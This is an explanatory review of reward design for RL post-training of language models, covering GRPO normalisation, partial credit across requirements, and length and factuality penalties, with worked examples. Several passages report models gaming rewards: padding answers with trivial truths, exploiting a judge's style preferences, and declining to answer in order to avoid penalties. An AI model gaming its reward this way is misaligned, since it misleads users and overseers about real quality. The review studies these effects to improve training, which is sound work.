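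Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, tested this change on a reasoning model that got no reward for answers over 4,000 tokens, a cutoff that initially left about half the prompts without a signal. With GRPO's normalisation, accuracy on competition problems kept falling as answers became shorter. With batch normalisation, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about 3 percentage points higher at a similar length. Hu and colleagues also report higher average accuracy than GRPO (24.1% compared with 22.6%) when a model uses Python to solve mathematical problems, but their method changes the KL term too.

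*Magistral*, however, found no significant difference between normalising by group, by minibatch and not at all. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques for reasoning models, suggests a reason for the mixed results. Dividing by the standard deviation destabilised training on easy problems, where rewards were nearly identical, but made little difference on hard ones, where rewards varied more. The benefit of batch normalisation probably depends on how many groups have nearly uniform rewards.

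Some methods also subtract the batch's mean, so the advantages again reflect the absolute level of the reward. A group in which every output fails then gets negative advantages instead of zeros, but they are all equal, so they still don't distinguish one output from another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that subtracting a baseline preserves the expected gradient, so changing the baseline mainly changes the noise. In *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025), full batch normalisation made training almost ineffective because the difficulty of each query dominated the advantages.

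Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues instead mix GRPO's advantage with a second one measured from a fixed reward of 0.5. The reward r is the fraction of constraints an output meets, and the second advantage is 2√C × (r − 0.5) for C constraints, with a weight of 0.2. If four outputs each meet one constraint out of four, each gets a combined advantage of −0.2 instead of zero. But if one of them meets none, the other three still get about +0.26. On the paper's own test prompts, the change raised the share of outputs meeting every constraint from 29.0% to 32.6% for one small model, but only from 24.8% to 24.9% for another.

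Developers can also drop the division. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, subtract the group mean and multiply by a fixed factor of 6. In a diagnostic run, rewards rose faster and peaked higher than with the usual division. But the developer then has to get the scale right. With a hinge of 0.02 a word and no extra factor, the four original summaries would get advantages between +0.28 and −0.43, and a reward with a wider range could easily outweigh them.

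### Normalising each reward separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each reward separately within the group before adding the rewards up. Its example has two outputs and two pass/fail rewards. If one output fails both checks, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether the other output passes one check or both. Separate normalisation doubles these advantages to −1.41 and +1.41 when the other output passes both.

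Separate normalisation does not recover every distinction that GRPO loses. The *GDPO* paper also considers three outputs that score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other. Their totals are equal, so GRPO gives no signal. The paper states that separate normalisation would give one, but with equal weights the two sets of advantages cancel exactly.

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, rewarding both correct calls and correct format. Normalising the two rewards separately rather than as a sum raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct format from 76.3% to 80.7%. When they kept the summed reward but stopped dividing by the standard deviation, correct format fell to 0%, possibly because the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. Dividing by the standard deviation strengthens the format signal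 in groups where correctness hardly varies.

Girgis and colleagues compared the two orders of calculation while adjusting the penalty weights during training. On grade-school mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 88.7% accuracy with separate normalisation and 73.1% when they added the rewards first. Separate normalisation also made its answers about twice as long, at 257 tokens instead of 120, so part of the accuracy gap comes from a different trade-off between accuracy and brevity.

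Normalising each reward separately makes the weights between rewards easier to interpret, but it removes their original scales. In the last column of the table, changing the penalty per word would have no effect. Only a weight applied after normalisation matters, and even that may have less influence than expected. In *GDPO*, cutting the weight of a threshold length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on a mathematics competition by at most 1.3 percentage points. The change was this small with both methods, so the cancellation in GRPO cannot fully explain it. Liu and colleagues attribute it to the length reward being much easier to earn than the correctness reward.

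*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) computes a separate length advantage by comparing only the correct answers in a group. It multiplies this advantage by the share of correct answers, so the pressure to be brief nearly disappears on hard problems. But the advantage depends on each answer's length relative to the others, so it favours shorter answers without teaching any particular limit.

### Finding outputs that comply

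Changing the normalisation does not create compliant outputs. A common approach is to discard groups with identical rewards and sample new prompts until the batch is full, a technique called dynamic sampling in DAPO. In *DLER*, a model trained without dynamic sampling settled at answers of about 2,000 tokens, well below the 4,000-token limit. With it, the model first shortened its answers and then gradually used more of the allowance.

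The discarded groups would have contributed nothing, so the benefit comes from their replacements, which can take many more outputs to find. At a compliance rate of 1%, filling a batch with 512 mixed groups of eight takes about 6,600 groups, or 53,000 outputs instead of 4,096. Training also concentrates on prompts that the model sometimes gets right and leaves out those it always fails. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes GRESO, a variant that reduces the extra sampling by using earlier rewards to predict which prompts to skip before generating any outputs.

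In *Replay Failures as Successes*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) take a failed output, delete the unmet constraints from its instruction, and train on the output as a success for the shorter instruction. A 130-word summary in the right format would become a success for an instruction whose only constraint is the format. The model can then learn from the failed output, but the method supplies no example of a 100-word summary.

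The developer can also start with a looser limit and lower it as the summaries get shorter. In the example with an average of 123 words, a limit of 120 raises the compliance rate from 1% to 38%, and about 98% of groups of eight become mixed. *DLER* describes an earlier method, ThinkPrune, that trains in several rounds with increasingly strict token limits. The second stage of DLER's own method lowers the cutoff to 2,000 tokens only for questions that the model already answers reliably.

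The size of each reduction in the word limit has to suit how much output lengths vary. If, after training, the model's outputs average about 117 words with a standard deviation of 3, lowering the limit from 120 to 110 brings the compliance rate back to about 1%. Until the final stage, the grader also rewards outputs that break the real limit, just as a graded penalty does.

### Starting graded and ending sharp

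The training signal can also disappear suddenly when a developer keeps the limit fixed and gradually sharpens the penalty. Suppose the penalty is a sigmoid centred on 100 words, applied to the four summaries that are 5 to 40 words over. With a width of 5 words, the advantages are +1.57, +0.16, −0.78 and −0.95. With a width of 1 word, the four losses differ by less than 0.01 points, but GRPO still gives +1.73 to the shortest summary and about −0.58 to each of the others. With a width of 0.1 words, a computer rounds all four losses to exactly 1, which leaves no signal.

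Published schedules mostly change the weights of different rewards instead of the shape of one penalty. Weng and colleagues begin with a graded overall quality score alongside a rubric and pass/fail checks, and reduce the weight of the overall score to zero over 800 steps. They reason that early outputs differ a lot in general quality, while later ones differ mainly in specific requirements. Zhang and colleagues use a similar idea to choose which failures to replay. They favour varied outputs at first, then give 5% more weight at every step to the share of constraints met.

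*Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) changes the sign of a length penalty during training, rewarding longer reasoning early and penalising it later. It argues that a fixed penalty shortens answers before the model has learned to solve the problems. The best length at the end of training depends only on the final penalty, so any benefit from changing the sign must come from what the model learns earlier in training.

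A more demanding target can also backfire. When Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues replaced their fixed reference point with one that rose as the model improved, the model drifted far from its starting point and earned less reward than under ordinary GRPO.

Group normalisation can produce a similar transition without a schedule. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) shows that when one reward is constant within a group, a second reward can restore the missing variance. A developer could combine a threshold penalty of 1 point with a slope of only 0.001 points a word. When all four summaries fail, they all receive the same threshold penalty, so it cancels out and the slope produces the full advantages of +1.03, +0.65, −0.09 and −1.59. When a compliant summary joins them, it gets +2.00 and the others get between −0.47 and −0.55, so GRPO no longer reinforces the near misses.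 This works only if the slope is the main source of variation in the failing groups. If a judge's scores vary by even a few hundredths of a point, that variation will largely determine which failures GRPO reinforces.

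## Should an output that meets only some requirements earn partial credit?

Many instructions combine several requirements. For example, a user might ask for a summary with at most 100 words, exactly five bullet points, and no personal names. If the model returns five bullet points with no names but uses 101 words, the output meets two of the three requirements, and the developer has to decide how much reward it earns.

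Under all-or-nothing scoring, an output earns 1 point if it meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Under share-met scoring, its score is the fraction of requirements it meets. Graded credit also depends on the size of each miss, so a near miss earns most of that requirement's share and a wide miss earns little. A gate makes the rest of the reward depend on one requirement, and all-or-nothing scoring in effect makes every requirement a gate. An output that fails a gate earns nothing, or a fixed low score, however well it does on the other requirements.

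| Summary | All-or-nothing | Share met | Graded credit | Share met, gate on names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words, 5 bullets, no names | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 words, 5 bullets, no names | 0 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| 160 words, 5 bullets, no names | 0 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 101 words, 4 bullets, no names | 0 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| 100 words, 5 bullets, one name | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |

For the two counts, the graded column uses e^(−3v), where v is the size of the miss divided by the number requested. The ban on names stays pass/fail, and the score is the average over the three requirements. The rules produce different rankings as well as different scores. Share-met scoring ranks the 160-word summary above the one with 101 words and four bullets, while graded credit ranks it below.

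The same arithmetic applies to qualities that code cannot check, if a grader marks the output against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026), a paper on training with rubrics, combines the marks either by giving credit only when every criterion is met or by giving credit for the share of criteria met. A criterion is called a gate if failing it cancels the credit for all the others.

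All-or-nothing scoring suits fixed templates and machine-readable text, where, as Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues note, one broken requirement often makes an answer unusable. But complete successes can be rare. If a model meets each requirement 80% of the time, independently, it meets all of five requirements in 33% of outputs and all of twelve in 7%. A gate on a single requirement would let 80% through. Partial credit gives the algorithm differences to learn from when no output in a group succeeds completely, but the model may learn to produce partial successes and improve no further.

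### How a mediocre output can hold training back

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that a likely output with a fairly good reward can delay training for an arbitrarily long time. They analyse a simplified model with one prompt and a fixed list of possible outputs. Each output has an adjustable number called a logit, and raising it makes the output more likely. If training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward, each logit grows at the rate

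probability of the output × (its reward − the current average reward).

How much an output's probability grows therefore depends on how common the output already is as well as how good it is. In the paper's toy case, the best output earns 1 point, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and three bad ones earn −1 each. In one version, the model starts with a 5% chance of the best output, 50% of the mediocre one and 15% of each bad one, so the average reward is 0.

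| Output | Starting probability | Logit growth with true rewards | Logit growth if the mediocre output earns −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 | 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.50 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.50 × (−0.1) = −0.05 |
| Each bad output | 0.15 | 0.15 × (−1) = −0.15 | 0.15 × (−0.1) = −0.015 |

With the true rewards, the mediocre output's logit grows eight times as fast as the best output's. Since probabilities have to add up to 1, the best output becomes less likely at first, even though it has the highest reward.

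Learning then slows down. Suppose the model now produces the mediocre output 99.9% of the time and the best one 0.1% of the time. The average reward is about 0.8, so the best output's advantage has shrunk to 0.2, and its logit grows at only 0.0002, 250 times slower than at the start. The model still comes to favor the best output eventually, because that output has the highest reward, but it has to get there from a point where it almost never produces it.

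If the designer scores the mediocre output at −1, as if it were bad, only the best output has a positive advantage, and the model moves towards it directly. This is the beneficial error in the paper's title. Shang and colleagues ran the toy case with the best output starting at a probability of 5%, 10% and 15%, and the delay under the true rewards was longest at 5%. They saw similar trends when they estimated the gradient from sampled outputs.

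The theorem bounds the delay in terms of p, the starting probability of the best output. Under the true rewards, the best output's probability keeps falling until the mediocre output has all but roughly p^(14/13) of the total probability. Shifting probability away from the mediocre output then takes at least a constant times p^(−14/13). If the mediocre output earns the lowest reward instead, training takes at most a constant times 1/p. The gap between the two times grows without bound as p approaches zero.

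However, the ratio that these bounds guarantee grows only as p^(−1/13), so p must become ten trillion times smaller for the guaranteed ratio to grow tenfold. The proof also requires particular starting conditions. With a mediocre reward of 0.8, for example, the bad outputs must start with a combined probability of at most 8%. They start at 45% in the toy case above, so the stall can occur well outside these conditions.

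At the start of training, the variance in reward is 0.82 under the true rewards and only 0.19 under the distorted ones. Low variance is a familiar cause of slow training, but it can't explain this early stage. The variance under the true rewards collapses later, once nearly every output is the mediocre one.

The theorem assumes that raising one output's logit leaves the others alone, but in a neural network the logits of similar outputs tend to rise and fall together. Shang and colleagues prove that if the best and mediocre outputs are similar in this way, rewarding the mediocre one need not keep the model from reaching the best one, and if they are extremely similar, it may even be necessary. If raising one output's logit lowers the other's, the delay grows, and the model may never reach the best output. A 101-word summary is probably more similar to a 100-word one than a summary with the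 right number of bullets is to a summary of the right length. By this reasoning, credit for nearly meeting a requirement is safer than credit for meeting a different one.

### Two requirements of unequal difficulty

Shang and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model from Alibaba. They added the same two requirements to each of 4,000 prompts. The requirements came from IFBench, a benchmark of checkable instructions such as starting the response with a verb. They trained the model with GRPO under two rewards. One gave 0.5 points for each requirement met, and the other gave 1 point for meeting both and nothing otherwise.

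When the model initially met one requirement much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while all-or-nothing scoring could teach it both. When it initially met the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work well. The paper reports the same pattern for two other small models, Llama-3.2-3B and OLMo-2-1B.

Suppose one of eight outputs in a GRPO group meets both requirements, five meet only the easier one and two meet neither. If meeting one requirement earns half credit, the complete output gets an advantage of +1.88, each of the five partial ones gets +0.21, and the two failures get −1.46 each. All-or-nothing scoring gives the complete output +2.65 and every other output −0.38. Training therefore makes the partial outputs more likely under partial credit and less likely under all-or-nothing scoring.

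Once every output meets the easier requirement, giving partial credit no longer makes a difference, because each group has at most two distinct rewards and the size of the gap between them doesn't affect the GRPO update. But by then, outputs that meet both requirements may have become too rare to appear in a group.

All-or-nothing scoring was unreliable. In the main experiment, the model learned both requirements in about half of the runs and neither in the other half, whereas with partial credit it learned one. The outcome under all-or-nothing scoring depended on whether enough complete outputs happened to appear during training. It varied even when the researchers fixed the random seed, because the hardware's calculations are not perfectly repeatable.

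The model also learned some pairs with very different starting rates quickly with partial credit. All-or-nothing scoring failed on some of these, often because almost no initial output met both requirements. Shang and colleagues tried several pairs and reported ones that illustrate each kind of behaviour, so the experiment shows that partial credit can stall training but not how often it does. For cases where almost no output meets every requirement at the start, they cite Sun and colleagues, who got better results by starting with partial rewards and then switching to all-or-nothing ones than by using all-or-nothing rewards throughout.

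### More requirements and smaller groups

Partial credit did better with longer instructions. *ScopeIF* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trained two larger Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on about 17,000 instructions with 1 to 12 requirements each (4.83 on average). Many of the requirements apply to several parts of an answer, such as writing ten titles of exactly eight words each. A pass/fail check gives zero whether one title is a word too long or all ten are.

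To grade such a requirement, Wen and colleagues measure each part's violation v relative to the scale of the limit and give that part a credit of e^(−3v). They then take the geometric mean over the parts, which equals e^(−3 × average v). If one of the ten titles has nine words, its violation is 1/8, and the whole requirement earns 0.96. If all ten titles have nine words, the requirement earns 0.69.

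Simply averaging these credits over all requirements lets near misses add up. In the example at the start of the section, the summary with 101 words and four bullets meets only one requirement but earns 0.84, more than the 160-word summary that meets two. Wen and colleagues prevent this with the formula

R = (number of requirements met + average credit of the unmet ones) / total number of requirements.

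Partial credit for all missed requirements together counts for less than one met requirement, so an output that meets m of n requirements scores at least m/n and less than (m + 1)/n. This lowers the score of the summary with 101 words and four bullets from 0.84 to 0.59, below the 160-word summary's 0.72.

This guarantees the order of the scores but not a large gap between them. When only one requirement is unmet, the formula gives the same result as plain averaging, so the 101-word summary with five bullets still earns 0.99. Suppose GRPO compares it with one fully compliant summary and two 160-word ones that meet the other requirements. The compliant summary gets an advantage of +1.04 and the 101-word one gets +0.96. The built-in jump for meeting another requirement is substantial when several are unmet but can be almost zero when only one is left.

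The table compares four rewards on the same training data. The average covers four instruction-following benchmarks, and "all met" is the percentage of 1,000 test instructions on which the model met every requirement.

| Reward | 4B average | 4B all met | 8B average | 8B all met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.6 | 5.2 | 42.2 | 7.2 |
| All-or-nothing | 47.3 | 10.5 | 49.4 | 14.2 |
| Share met | 50.0 | 12.8 | 53.3 | 17.7 |
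| Plain graded credit | 51.6 | 14.1 | 53.5 | 16.0 |
| Graded credit with the formula above | 52.8 | 15.3 | 55.2 | 19.6 |

The largest improvement over all-or-nothing scoring came from rewarding each requirement separately, which added 2.7 points to the 4B model's average and 3.9 to the 8B model's. Plain graded credit then added 1.6 points for the 4B model and only 0.2 for the 8B model. It also raised the 4B model's rate of complete success from 12.8% to 14.1% but lowered the 8B model's from 17.7% to 16.0%. With 1,000 test instructions, differences of this size could easily be chance. The 8B model's gap between all-or-nothing scoring (14.2%) and the full formula (19.6%) is too large to be explained by chance.

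The full formula beat plain averaging on most measures but not all. On IFHierBench, a benchmark of layered instructions, the 4B model met every requirement on 20.7% of prompts after training with plain averaging and on 18.8% after training with the full formula.

Group size may explain much of the difference from the experiment with two requirements. Wen and colleagues sampled 8 outputs per instruction, while Shang and colleagues sampled 96 for Qwen3-1.7B. If 7.2% of outputs are complete successes, as for the untrained 8B model on the test set, at most about 45% of groups of 8 contain one. Nearly every group of 96 does if the rate is the same for every prompt. All-or-nothing scoring therefore provided far less training signal in *ScopeIF*. The instructions also varied, so the model couldn't learn to meet the same easy requirement every time and ignore the same hard one.

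Grader errors also do more damage under all-or-nothing scoring, especially on long instructions. The judge in *ScopeIF* agreed with human annotators on 93.5% of individual requirements. If its errors were independent, it would grade all five requirements of an instruction correctly only about 71% of the time. When the judge wrongly fails one of the five, a compliant output loses its whole reward under all-or-nothing scoring, but only a fifth of it if the reward is the share of requirements met.

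### Opposite results on the same data

Two papers compared all-or-nothing scoring with partial credit for the share of requirements met, using the same set of about 16,000 instructions and three of the same models, and got opposite results. Zhang and colleagues, who compiled the instructions, tested each model on seven benchmarks. Partial credit led to more outputs that met every requirement in 17 of the 21 comparisons, usually by a point or two. *Rubrics to Tokens* used four benchmarks, and all-or-nothing scoring did better on the main measure in 9 of the 12 comparisons.

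The results differed most for Llama-3.2-3B. On IFEval, a benchmark of simple checkable instructions, Zhang and colleagues got 79.1% when they rewarded the share of requirements met and 77.6% with all-or-nothing scoring. *Rubrics to Tokens* reports 68.2% and 76.2% for the same two methods. In that paper, the model rewarded for the share of requirements met finished below its starting score of 70.6%. Its training became unstable, and its success rates dropped sharply as it drifted away from its original behaviour.

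The two papers used different training software and different versions of the judging model, and their rankings also differed. A lead of a point or two in either paper is therefore weak evidence about the scoring rule.

Both papers attribute the weaknesses of scoring by the share of requirements met to "reward ambiguity". Suppose one summary has the right length but the wrong number of bullets, and another has the right number of bullets but is too long. They earn the same reward, so comparing them gives GRPO no training signal, although the model could learn from each how to meet the requirement that the other misses.

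*Rubrics to Tokens* tries to identify which words make an answer meet or fail each requirement. A separately trained model estimates how relevant each token is to each requirement. If an answer contains a forbidden word, most of the penalty falls on that word instead of being spread over the whole text. The method adds these token-level signals to the ordinary reward at half its weight.

With this addition, share-met training on Llama-3.2-3B stayed stable and reached 74.5% on IFEval. Since the overall scoring rule was the same as before, the earlier instability can't have come from partial credit alone. But all-or-nothing scoring with the same addition did better, at 79.5%.

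### Credit for a known wrong answer

Partial credit can also reward a specific mistake. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single competition problem, which was to count the pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The equation splits into two cases, with 67 and 51 solutions. These add up to 118, but x = y = 0 belongs to both cases, so the correct answer is 117.

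A correct answer earned 1 point and an answer of 118 earned 0.6. Any other answer earned credit for up to five steps of the solution, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25 points. An answer of 118 misses the last step, subtracting the double-counted pair, so its steps alone would have earned at most 0.35. The fixed score for 118 raised this to 0.6, the same as credit for all five steps.

The weights increase because Clay and colleagues wanted to avoid the kind of stall described above. If each step earned an equal 0.15 points, a model could earn 0.45 by stopping after three steps, whereas their weights give only 0.20. They also subtracted 0.3 points from wrong answers that went round in circles and 0.5 from any output without a clearly marked final answer, but never let the total fall below zero. Since the steps are worth at most 0.6, the second deduction cancels nearly all the credit they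 can earn.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers in 128 attempts, before and after training. Besides the ordinary model, Clay and colleagues prepared one version already trained on the correct answer and another trained to avoid it.

| Starting model | Before | Reward only for 117 | Reward with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Practised the correct answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
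| Trained to avoid it | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Partial credit helped the ordinary model a great deal, and the model did not get stuck on 118, which earned 0.6 points. Partial credit was hardly necessary for the model that had already practised. The third model never gave the correct answer, yet its average reward under partial credit rose to about 0.6.

Clay and colleagues interpret that rise as the model relearning the intermediate steps. But a model that always answered 118 would also average 0.6, and they do not report which wrong answers their model gave. Either way, the reward curve alone would suggest steady progress on a problem the model never solved.

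The experiment covers one problem and uses a reward built around its known solution, so it provides little evidence about general mathematical skill. Clay and colleagues also didn't test the credit for steps without the special rule for 118, so the effect of that rule is unknown.

Clay and colleagues trained models to reproduce a 68-character film quotation exactly. They compared a reward given only for exact matches with a graded reward, equal to 1 minus the proportion of characters that would have to change. Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5% exact matches, reached 48.8% with the graded reward and 10.0% with the exact-match reward. But a model that had already been trained on the quotation produced fewer exact matches with the graded reward than with the other. One wrong character lowered the graded reward by only about 0.015, and Clay and colleagues suggest that this did too little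 to favour an exact match over a close one.

### When one false claim vetoes the answer

A reward that gives no partial credit can work well when most outputs already get a lot right. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained models to make fewer false statements. Their reward is 1 if a judging model finds no contradiction between the answer and documents retrieved from the web, and 0 if it finds any, even if every other claim in the answer is true.

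They compared it with VeriScore, a continuous reward equal to the share of an answer's factual claims that the documents support. The results below are for Qwen3-8B. The AlpacaEval benchmark uses a language model to judge the general quality of answers.

| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Continuous (VeriScore) | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
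| Binary | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Both rewards greatly reduced false claims in long answers, the binary one slightly more. They differed mainly in general quality, which fell by 12.5 points under VeriScore and hardly changed under the binary reward.

A model can easily raise its share of correct claims by padding. If 8 of an answer's 10 claims are true, adding 10 obvious truths raises its score from 0.8 to 0.9. The padding gains nothing under the binary reward, because the two false claims are still there. Chen and colleagues found that models trained with VeriScore drifted towards vague, safe statements and irrelevant facts.

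The comparison changes the grader as well as the shape of the reward. VeriScore extracts individual claims and checks whether documents support them, while the binary reward checks the whole answer for contradictions. Chen and colleagues therefore ran further tests, including one that turned VeriScore into a pass/fail reward with a threshold of 0.5. Answer quality still suffered. Making the reward binary is evidently not enough by itself, although a threshold that allows half the claims to be unsupported is also far more lenient than rejecting any answer that contains a contradiction.

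In a closer test of the reward's shape, the researchers had the same judging model give a rating from 0 to 10 instead of a yes or no. The trained model then exploited the judge's preference for certain writing styles. This is the paper's best evidence that a coarser score can be harder to exploit, because the ratings let the model gain reward through style without removing any errors.

A model can also exploit the binary reward by making fewer claims. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being false, an answer with 10 claims has a 60% chance of containing no false ones and earning the reward, while an answer with 20 claims has only a 36% chance. The expected share of true claims is 95% in both cases. An answer of "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns the full point.

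On questions from PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, the trained Qwen3-8B declined to answer 55% of the time. It would have got most of those questions wrong, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22% to 40%. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

The reward alone does not explain why the model kept those correct claims, since dropping them would have been safer. Chen and colleagues credit the KL term, which holds the model close to its original behaviour. When they set its coefficient to 0.001 in a separate test, the model produced very short, uninformative answers. Raising it to 0.003 prevented this.

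Continuous rewards for factuality can also discourage short answers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), a later paper that uses both kinds of reward as baselines, describes a version of the VeriScore reward with added terms for detail and relevance. A developer who replaces such a reward with a simple veto also loses those terms and must rely on the KL term or a separate reward for detail to keep answers informative.

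## Which shapes work best for length limits?

A program can count words exactly, so researchers can use length limits to compare penalty shapes without an unreliable grader. The most direct comparison comes from Fujikoshi and Okadome, who trained the small models Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Gemma-3-1b-it to summarise news articles in English and Japanese. They used GRPO with four outputs per prompt and changed only the reward.

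Each prompt set a target of 50 to 150 words, or a corresponding number of characters in Japanese. It asked for exactly that length, about that length (within 10%), at most that length, more than that length, or a length between two numbers. The threshold reward gave 1 point for compliance and 0 otherwise. The hinge deducted a point for every word by which a summary missed the allowed length. Two "proximity" rewards, one decreasing linearly and the other exponentially, also fell when a summary complied with an "at most" or "more than" instruction but missed the target by more than 10%.

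The table shows the percentage of 1,000 test summaries that met their instruction.

| Reward | Llama, English | Llama, Japanese | Gemma, English | Gemma, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.1 | 29.8 | 39.9 | 28.9 |
| Threshold | 49.9 | 28.6 | 47.7 | 28.4 |
| Hinge | 70.5 | 54.1 | 57.1 | 40.1 |
| Linear proximity | 59.6 | 49.0 | 56.6 | 40.2 |
| Exponential proximity | 61.2 | 50.2 | 57.4 | 43.4 |

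The hinge beat the threshold in all four settings, by 9 to 26 percentage points. In Japanese, the threshold left both models slightly worse than before training. A difference in penalty size can't explain these results, because length was the only thing rewarded and GRPO's normalisation therefore cancelled the penalty coefficient.

### Where the threshold fell behind

The results for Llama in English, split by type of instruction, suggest why the threshold did badly. The third column shows an estimate of how many groups of four initially contained both passes and failures, assuming that all prompts of a type were equally hard. Under a threshold, only those groups give a training signal.

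| Instruction | Before training (%) | Groups with a signal (%) | Threshold (%) | Hinge (%) | Exponential proximity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| About | 9.5 | 33 | 23.5 | 77.0 | 79.5 |
| Between | 33.0 | 79 | 56.5 | 83.0 | 64.5 |
| More than | 28.5 | 73 | 73.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 |
| At most | 99.0 | 4 | 95.5 | 96.5 | 61.5 |

The threshold helped most with "more than" and "between", where the model already succeeded about a third of the time. It helped least with "exactly", where almost every group failed. The hinge rarely produced an exact match either, but it cut the average miss on those prompts from 37 words to 6.

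The "at most" row differs from the others. The untrained model already complied 99% of the time because it wrote very short summaries. The reported scores imply that these fell, on average, about 33 words short of 90% of the limit (90 words for a limit of 100). After training with the hinge, the gap was still about 19 words. With the exponential reward it was close to zero, but 38.5% of the summaries exceeded the limit, by about 5 words on average.

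Fujikoshi and Okadome give much the same explanation for the difference. Under the hinge, any short summary satisfies an "at most" instruction, so the model can easily comply. The proximity rewards push the model into a narrow band near the limit, where it can easily write 101 words instead of 100. The "at most" instructions account for 7.0 of the 9.3 points by which the hinge beat the exponential reward on Llama in English.

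But the model could have broken the limit less often and earned more under the exponential reward by writing slightly shorter summaries. The reward penalised each word over the limit about twice as heavily as each word below the 90% mark, yet the summaries were on average 1.9 words over the limit and only 0.4 words below the 90% mark. The model had not learned to leave a margin for its own imprecision.

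Gemma showed no such trade-off. The exponential reward matched the hinge in English (57.4% against 57.1% of summaries) and beat it in Japanese.

There was only one training run for each combination of model, language and reward. The paper's significance tests measure how reliably two trained models differ on the test articles, not whether a second run would give the same ranking. One comparison suggests that factors other than the reward's shape had a large effect. By the published formulas, the hinge and linear proximity rewards are identical for "between" instructions, yet in English the Llama model trained with the hinge complied with 83% of them and the one trained with linear proximity complied with 65%. (The reported scores imply that linear proximity also gave a 1-point bonus for landing in the range, which makes its lower rate more surprising.) Learning from the other instructions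 may have carried over, or the runs may have differed by chance. The threshold reward did worse than the three graded rewards in every setting, and that result is much safer to rely on than the order of the graded rewards.

None of the rewards measured content. A judging model scored Llama's summaries of the English articles out of 20. The average score fell from 17.8 to 17.1 with the hinge reward and to 17.2 with the exponential reward, but only to 17.7 with the threshold, which had also changed the lengths least. One 56-word summary, written for a 60-word limit, stated that a dead woman's family was appealing against a verdict, but according to the article it was the convicted men who could appeal.

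More recent systems also use graded penalties for lengths of this kind. *LARFT* (2026) trains models to follow word-count instructions with a reward between 0 and 1 that is piecewise linear in the relative length error. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) trains a model to imitate human users and penalizes replies whose length differs from that of the real reply by more than a set tolerance. Beyond that tolerance, the penalty rises linearly, more steeply for short replies than for long ones, up to a cap of 0.25 or 0.40 depending on the type of data.

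### Cutting off long reasoning

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers limit this text mainly to save computing time, so they judge a penalty by its effect on accuracy and average length. Small differences in the length of a single answer, such as 3,990 tokens versus 4,010, rarely matter to them.

The simplest method is truncation. Generation stops at a set number of tokens during training, and an unfinished answer gets the same reward as a wrong one. This is an unusual threshold penalty because the model never produces anything beyond the limit.

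*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how truncation affects answer length and accuracy by training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, with different cutoffs. A cutoff of 8,192 tokens reduced the average answer length on four mathematics benchmarks from 10,177 tokens to 2,915, while average accuracy fell only from 56.9% to 55.3%.

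Accuracy fell most on hard problems. With a cutoff of 4,096 tokens, it fell from 83.9% to 77.7% on MATH500, a set of comparatively easy problems. On AIME 2024, a difficult competition, it fell from 28.9% to 19.2%, a loss of a third. More than 75% of the model's AIME answers had originally exceeded 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on MATH500. Truncation therefore penalized a lot of AIME reasoning that might have led to a correct answer.

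*DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, addresses the same problem. *DAPO* argues that penalising sound reasoning for its length adds noise to the reward, because the penalty doesn't distinguish bad reasoning from excessive length. *FLOORA* adapts its ramp from *DAPO*'s "soft overlong punishment". This penalty rises from 0 to 1 point over the last L_cache tokens before the maximum length, L_max, so an answer of L tokens in that range loses (L − L_max + L_cache) / L_cache points.

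In their experiments, L_max was 20,480 tokens and L_cache was 4,096, so the penalty began at 16,384. Before any penalty, a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one −1. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway up the ramp, earned 0.5 points. At the cutoff, a correct answer earned 0, still more than the −1 for a short wrong answer.

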